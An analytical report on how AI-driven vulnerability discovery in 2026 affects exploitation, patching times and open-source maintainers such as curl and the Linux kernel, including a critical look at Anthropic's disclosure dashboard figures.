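Google saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws is higher, at 1.4%, but has fallen from 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Both are far below the break-even of about 9% in the earlier example. This is good evidence against the view that defenders would be safer if nobody looked for flaws.

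The share is less reassuring about the number of attacks. It falls whenever disclosures grow faster than attacks, even if attacks are also growing, as they were in Google's data. It counts only attacks that somebody noticed, and attackers had had only a few weeks to exploit the flaws published in August. It also averages over very different software, from little-used programs whose flaws may interest nobody to companies' remote-access servers, where a single flaw may attract several groups at once.

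AI tends to find more serious flaws, at least where researchers have used it so far. According to Google, half of the flaws that AI probably discovered let an attacker run code on someone else's machine over a network, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point AI agents at important infrastructure. Public records miss many flaws found by AI, because catalogue entries have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix their own services without requesting an entry.

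Attackers don't yet seem to favour AI-found flaws. The earlier figure of 14 exploited flaws out of 1,061 comes from Garrity, who notes that this 1.3% rate is about the same as for all flaws. He concludes that people have overhyped the danger relative to the evidence so far. But he also found that only 126 of the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic had announced had been published as CVEs. Most had therefore not yet become n-days, so the low number of attacks is weak evidence of what will happen when their fixes come out.

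Attackers quickly exploited a flaw that Hacktron AI, an AI research agent, found in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, which lets technicians control other people's computers. The flaw let them run commands without logging in. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of its public disclosure and five more within seven. The groups gained greater privileges on the machines, stole data and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency.

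The case fits the patch gap argument well, since a tool used for defense found the flaw and attackers exploited it once it was public. Google's account doesn't show that the attackers used AI, and skilled groups could attack a published flaw this quickly before AI. The account also doesn't show whether someone would have found and secretly used the flaw if Hacktron hadn't reported it.

### Attacks that need no fix

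AI may also let attackers start before they have a patch to study. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an August note by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language. Madhavapeddy found that his AI agents could produce an exploit when he had only a rough idea of the flaw. He could have been using it well before the public patch.

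This is one maintainer's experience with one flaw, and he may have known better than most attackers where to look. If others can do the same, the repair time is dangerous as well as the patch gap, since anyone who gets an early warning could let slip enough for an AI to find the flaw. Simon Willison commented that open-source projects will need new procedures if a vague description can become an exploit this fast.

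In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks, in which software performs steps that used to need a person. That could further shorten the time between a fix and an attack, and would let the same number of criminals attack more organizations.

### How long installation takes

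The most widely cited installation figures come from Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report. The 2026 edition looked at more than 13,000 organizations and at flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organizations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. Zafran's *Patches take weeks, exploits take hours* adds that the share entirely unfixed rose from 12% to 16%.

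Organizations had the most reason to fix these flaws quickly, so others may well take longer. Verizon's breach data run only to October 2025, before AI began finding flaws by the thousands. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of the breaches whose starting point was known, up from 20% the year before. Organizations were therefore already falling behind on installing fixes, and it is not yet known how they have handled the much larger number of flaws found in 2026.

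The security company Qualys, which supplied data to Verizon, gives more detail in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). The analysis draws on more than a billion records covering four years, each about a flaw that CISA had listed. Four weeks after listing, 35% of the 2025 cases were still open, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or some 47 million cases, stayed open much longer.

Qualys nevertheless puts the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it at nine days, the same as before. This is probably so much lower than Verizon's 43 days because the two medians measure different things. If a company patches 990 of its 1,000 machines within a week and the last ten after six weeks, the typical machine is patched within a week, but the company takes six weeks to patch them all. Attackers can get in through a single unpatched machine, as they did at Equifax.

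Abbasi blames the growing workload. The number of cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and organizations closed more of them in 2025 than ever. He argues that hiring people or buying more of the usual tools can't close the gap, and recommends automated repair. Qualys sells security software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the workload figures support his point that defenders fell behind even though they were closing more cases.

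Verizon wonders whether installation speed has a natural limit. In a passage quoted by runZero's *Beyond bugs*, it observes that organizations at their best fix only 30% to 40% of cases in the first week after detection. At that rate, most BeyondTrust customers would still have been exposed when the sixth group began its attacks. But this limit doesn't apply to software that updates itself without waiting for people to approve and schedule each update.

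Patching speed also varies widely by software. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) covers nearly 500 organizations and 13 million devices and other assets. The organizations fixed half of their flaws in Microsoft and Google products in about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP. These figures include flaws that nobody was attacking, which organizations can reasonably leave for later, so they aren't directly comparable with Verizon's.

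The difference also affects who loses most when attackers speed up. By the formula used earlier, cutting the attackers' delay from 30 days to four more than doubles exposure if half of the open systems install the fix every 22 days. If that takes 900 days, exposure rises by only 2%, because nearly every system was still open after 30 days. Faster exploits therefore do the most harm to organizations that patch fairly quickly. For very slow ones, the greater danger is that more attackers will come.

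### The cost of hurrying

CISA now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws, such as those attackers are already exploiting, within as little as three days. Fixing every flaw that quickly would leave little time for testing. The director of national intelligence attributed a November 2026 outage at the US National Security Agency to the rush to patch flaws found by AI, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, 2026). This is one official's explanation of one outage, so we can't infer from it how often hurried patches fail.

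Whether to test an update before installing it depends on which is the greater risk, an outage caused by the update or a break-in during testing. Suppose testing takes a week and prevents an outage for one update in 200, and an outage does a tenth as much harm as a break-in. Installing at once is then better only if the chance of a break-in during that week is above 1/200 × 1/10, or one in 2,000. The chance is probably lower than this for an average published flaw, since attackers exploit few flaws and reach only some of the organizations that have them. It is far above one in 2,000 for a flaw in an internet-facing server that several groups are attacking.

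Organizations therefore gain more from fixing the right flaws quickly than from trying to fix all of them quickly. Some already try to predict which flaws attackers will use and fix those before CISA lists them. In Qualys's data, they closed 63.7 million cases this way in 2025, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of cases grew faster, so the share closed before listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

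Installing a fix immediately can also be the wrong first step if attackers exploited the flaw before the fix was released. In September 2026 Citrix patched two zero-days in NetScaler, a product that companies put between their networks and the internet. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's technology chief, advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before updating, because the patch might not remove an intruder already inside.

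## Whether open-source maintainers can keep up with AI bug reports

Users can install a fix only after somebody has written it. For open-source software, the maintainers have to do that, and in 2026 AI tools sent them far more bug reports than they were used to.

The best-documented case is curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its developers estimate that it has thirty billion installations, including in phones and cars. Daniel Stenberg has led the project for almost thirty years and often blogs about the security reports it gets.

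### What one report costs

According to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), when he gets a report he checks the claim, judges how serious the flaw is, writes a patch and works out when the bug entered the code. Then he writes a public advisory explaining the flaw. He also has to keep in touch with the person who reported it and with the rest of curl's security team.

A false report doesn't require a fix, but checking it can take longer than fixing a simple flaw. A report of a real flaw can include a working demonstration that the maintainer only has to run, whereas the maintainer may have to read a lot of code to rule out a flaw that doesn't exist. Someone using a chatbot can produce pages of plausible detail about an imaginary flaw in minutes, and a maintainer can spend hours refuting them.

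A batch of reports still takes more work overall when more of them are true. Suppose that checking a report takes two hours, and fixing and documenting a real flaw takes another eight. Ten reports with one real flaw take 28 hours, while ten with five take 60. The second batch is a better use of time, at 12 hours per fix instead of 28, but it more than doubles the workload. These numbers are invented, but curl went through a similar change.

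### From false reports to true ones

Stenberg began complaining about AI-written reports in 2024. At the time, curl ran a bug bounty that paid people for flaws the project confirmed, and some submitted whatever a chatbot told them in the hope of being paid. The project asked reporters to declare their use of AI, banned people who sent nonsense and shamed them in public, but the false reports kept coming. In January 2026, curl ended the bounty, which had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

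By then AI was also finding real flaws. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, counted six reports that week and called two of them "AI slop", meaning worthless AI output. Yet AI tools had found all three flaws that curl was preparing to announce. He later acknowledged more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports. In May 2026 he credited AI tools, mainly three of them, with between two and three hundred bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months.

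The period Stenberg calls "high quality chaos" began around March 2026. Reports came in at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. He already worked about 50 hours a week, and now spent almost all his days on security reports. In late May, curl had twelve confirmed flaws waiting for the next release, a record for the project. By mid-June there were eighteen, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

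Anthropic's Mythos model added little at first. In May somebody with access ran it on curl's code and sent Stenberg a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the other was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, though he noted that earlier tools had already found the easier bugs.

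Anthropic's later tools did better. In September one of its researchers used OSS Scanner, the company's new scanning service, to find one of the worst curl flaws in years. A malicious server could use the flaw to run commands on a computer uploading a file, although Stenberg considers a successful attack very difficult.

The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg (2026) writes that they felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features. When the month ended, he knew of no harm to users but said it was too early to tell. The pause added up to a month to the repair time of any flaw that a researcher found in July, and attackers could keep working during that time. But exhausted maintainers who quit would delay repairs for much longer.

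By October, false reports were no longer the main burden. Stenberg wrote that they had practically disappeared since the spring, and that the new challenge of handling many high-quality reports was much harder. By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026, almost as many as its bug bounty had paid for in about seven years.

Most true reports are about small problems, however. On 5 November OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdict:

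| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these described the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the flaw it warned about. A widely quoted count, that curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports, was made before the maintainers had finished their review. It is also easy to misread, because most of the reports that curl rejected as vulnerabilities still described real bugs. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities is low partly because curl had recently raised its standard for them. On 18 November, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

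The maintainers can't ignore minor flaws, because a reporter they turn down can appeal within the CVE system and get an entry anyway. Instead, since 26 October they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of past submissions were below high severity. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws. The details are public before the fix is written, and the release with the fix may follow several weeks later. This is a reasonable trade for minor flaws that other people's tools would probably find anyway, but a bad one for a serious flaw that somebody has underrated.

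### Is curl typical?

The Linux kernel has gone through much the same change. Willy Tarreau, the kernel developer Willison quotes, said that its private security list used to get two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week, but the additional reports were all slop. In early 2026 the list was getting five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

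In May Linus Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were reporting the same bugs, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. According to new kernel documentation quoted by Slashdot, most of the reports describe regular bugs that the finder has mistaken for security bugs. OSS Scanner also misclassified regular bugs as security bugs at curl.

Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that the Linux kernel project's rules now also send AI-found bugs through the public process, because secrecy only delays the fix.

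There are some signs that the kernel's maintainers are catching up. In September they described themselves as "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. By November, Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports, Torvalds thought that the worst might be over. In BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware. But this impression of progress is based on a few weeks of one project's work. Stenberg wrote in October that he expected no decrease at curl for several months.

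### Two weeks to fix, but few fixes

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with Mythos. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97, according to its new public dashboard, quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic also said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Yet maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported, or 14%.

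The two figures are compatible because an average repair time normally covers only flaws that have been fixed. Suppose maintainers receive ten reports and fix one after 10 days and another after 18. The average is 14 days, even if the other eight stay open for a year. Early on, the average will also be low because the slow repairs haven't finished yet.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes. Most reports were still well within the 90 days it then allowed, some maintainers had probably released fixes without announcing them, and the rest were overloaded. Several maintainers had said they were short of capacity, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly.

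The 90-day period no longer explains the unfixed reports, because by 2 November all 1,596 early reports were more than five months old. Anthropic knew of 629 fixes in total by then. Even if all of them were for the early reports, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known fix. Some of these may be duplicates, bugs that maintainers fixed without announcing it, or bugs they chose not to fix.

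Between the two dates, the number of reports from Anthropic grew by about 150 a week, while the number of known fixes grew by about 23 a week. Maintainers as a group were therefore not keeping up with these reports, and they also had reports from others to handle.

### 217 fixes or 629?

Anthropic's critics count even fewer fixes. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity writes that only 217 of 37,966 findings (0.6%) had been fixed by early November, and calls this "a staggering failure". Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, updated on 2 November, shows 629 fixes for 5,087 reports (12%) in 680 projects. Most of the difference comes from counting different things.

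| Stage | Count on 2 November | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 37,966 | Everything the models flagged, before any human check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that outside security firms checked |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real flaws, including ones already known |
| Reports sent | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review and 3,225 without it |
| Reports answered | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer responded |
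| Fixes | 629 | Fixes that Anthropic knows of |

VulnCheck divides by all candidate findings, but maintainers couldn't have fixed most of these because they hadn't been told about them. For judging whether maintainers keep up, 5,087 is the better denominator. The count of all candidates is more useful for judging how much danger remains, since attackers can find unreported flaws too. Outside firms had also confirmed about 4,100 findings beyond the 1,862 sent to maintainers after their review. Some of these were already known, but Anthropic says that many real flaws are still unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them, which adds a delay before the repair time starts.

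The two counts of fixes come from different parts of Anthropic's site. VulnCheck took its count of 217 from the ledger, which lists each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The ledger seems to lag behind the dashboard. In September, VulnCheck found 421 fixes on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. Over the next two months, the dashboard count rose by 208 and the ledger count by only 15. Garrity has also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work, so 217 is probably too low. He found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of the 442.

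VulnCheck also points out that the ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own findings, so the increase isn't evidence for Garrity's view that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic had already reported many of these duplicates, so maintainers received some bugs from the company more than once.

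Garrity has better grounds for questioning the company's "true positive rate" of 94.2%. It counts a finding as correct if the bug is real, even when the maintainers already know about it or see no reason to fix it. The rate therefore shows that the model seldom reports bugs that don't exist, but not how many of its reports are worth a maintainer's time.

### Reports that maintainers ask for

When Anthropic opened OSS Scanner to applications in October, it had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and reviewed about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). To address this backlog, Anthropic sends the model's findings directly to projects that sign up, without human review.

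*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which security professionals checked 97 findings from an early version of the scanner. They judged 85 good enough to report, 11 real but duplicates, and one wrong. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. These results look much better than curl's, but the test covered only findings the scanner rated high or critical, and it had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low.

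VulnCheck objects that the service shifts the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. It does, but projects choose to join and can pause the reports, and there is no fixed deadline for findings that nobody has reviewed. Stenberg thinks other people would probably have found the same 45 problems and reported them separately, but he may withdraw curl if the findings remain this trivial.

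The service also does little for the projects that struggle most. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with reports of serious flaws.

### Fixes and money

Torvalds wants people who find a bug with AI to send a patch as well. This saves time if the patch is right. At curl, a few of OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly what the maintainers needed, but more often somebody had to study the report and write the fix. Help from people has worked better. The security company AISLE found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities with its AI tool, and its employees also wrote several dozen changes to the code. Stenberg praises both the tool's accuracy and the skilled people behind it.

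Stenberg's preferred remedy is money to pay more developers. curl belongs to no company or foundation, and support contracts pay for some of its maintainers to work full time. Paying customers kept their support during the pause in July, which unintentionally gave worried users a reason to buy contracts, but Stenberg reports that no new customers signed up. Even with more money, new developers would need time to learn the code, and he wrote in May that it was already a little late for short-term help.

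In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund. According to SecurityWeek, the fund provides Claude usage credits to organizations that help maintainers. The credits can cover checking reports and drafting patches, but not a maintainer's salary.

### Thirty days

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 30-day limit for serious flaws starting in January, with another 14 days available to maintainers who are making progress. If maintainers don't respond within 15 days, the company will ask an outside coordinator for help and publish when the time runs out.

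The serious curl flaw shows how tight the deadline is. The team received the report on 15 September, confirmed it within hours and cut two weeks from its usual eight-week release cycle. It still took 29 days to release the fix, on 14 October. A project with fewer people, or one that wouldn't rush a release, could easily miss the deadline.

Many maintainers may not even answer in time. On 2 November, Anthropic had received no response to 1,452 of its 5,087 reports, or 29%. If maintainers leave reports unanswered at a similar rate in 2027, Anthropic could publish hundreds of flaws that have no fix. Without a patch, users could still turn off the affected software or shield it.

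The chance that someone else will find the same flaw is still a reason for the shorter period. Anthropic also promises not to send a project large numbers of reports without first trying to agree on a pace its maintainers can sustain. This makes the deadline easier to meet, because the 30 days start only when Anthropic sends the report. But while a report waits to be sent, the flaw is just as open to attack as it would be in the maintainers' queue.
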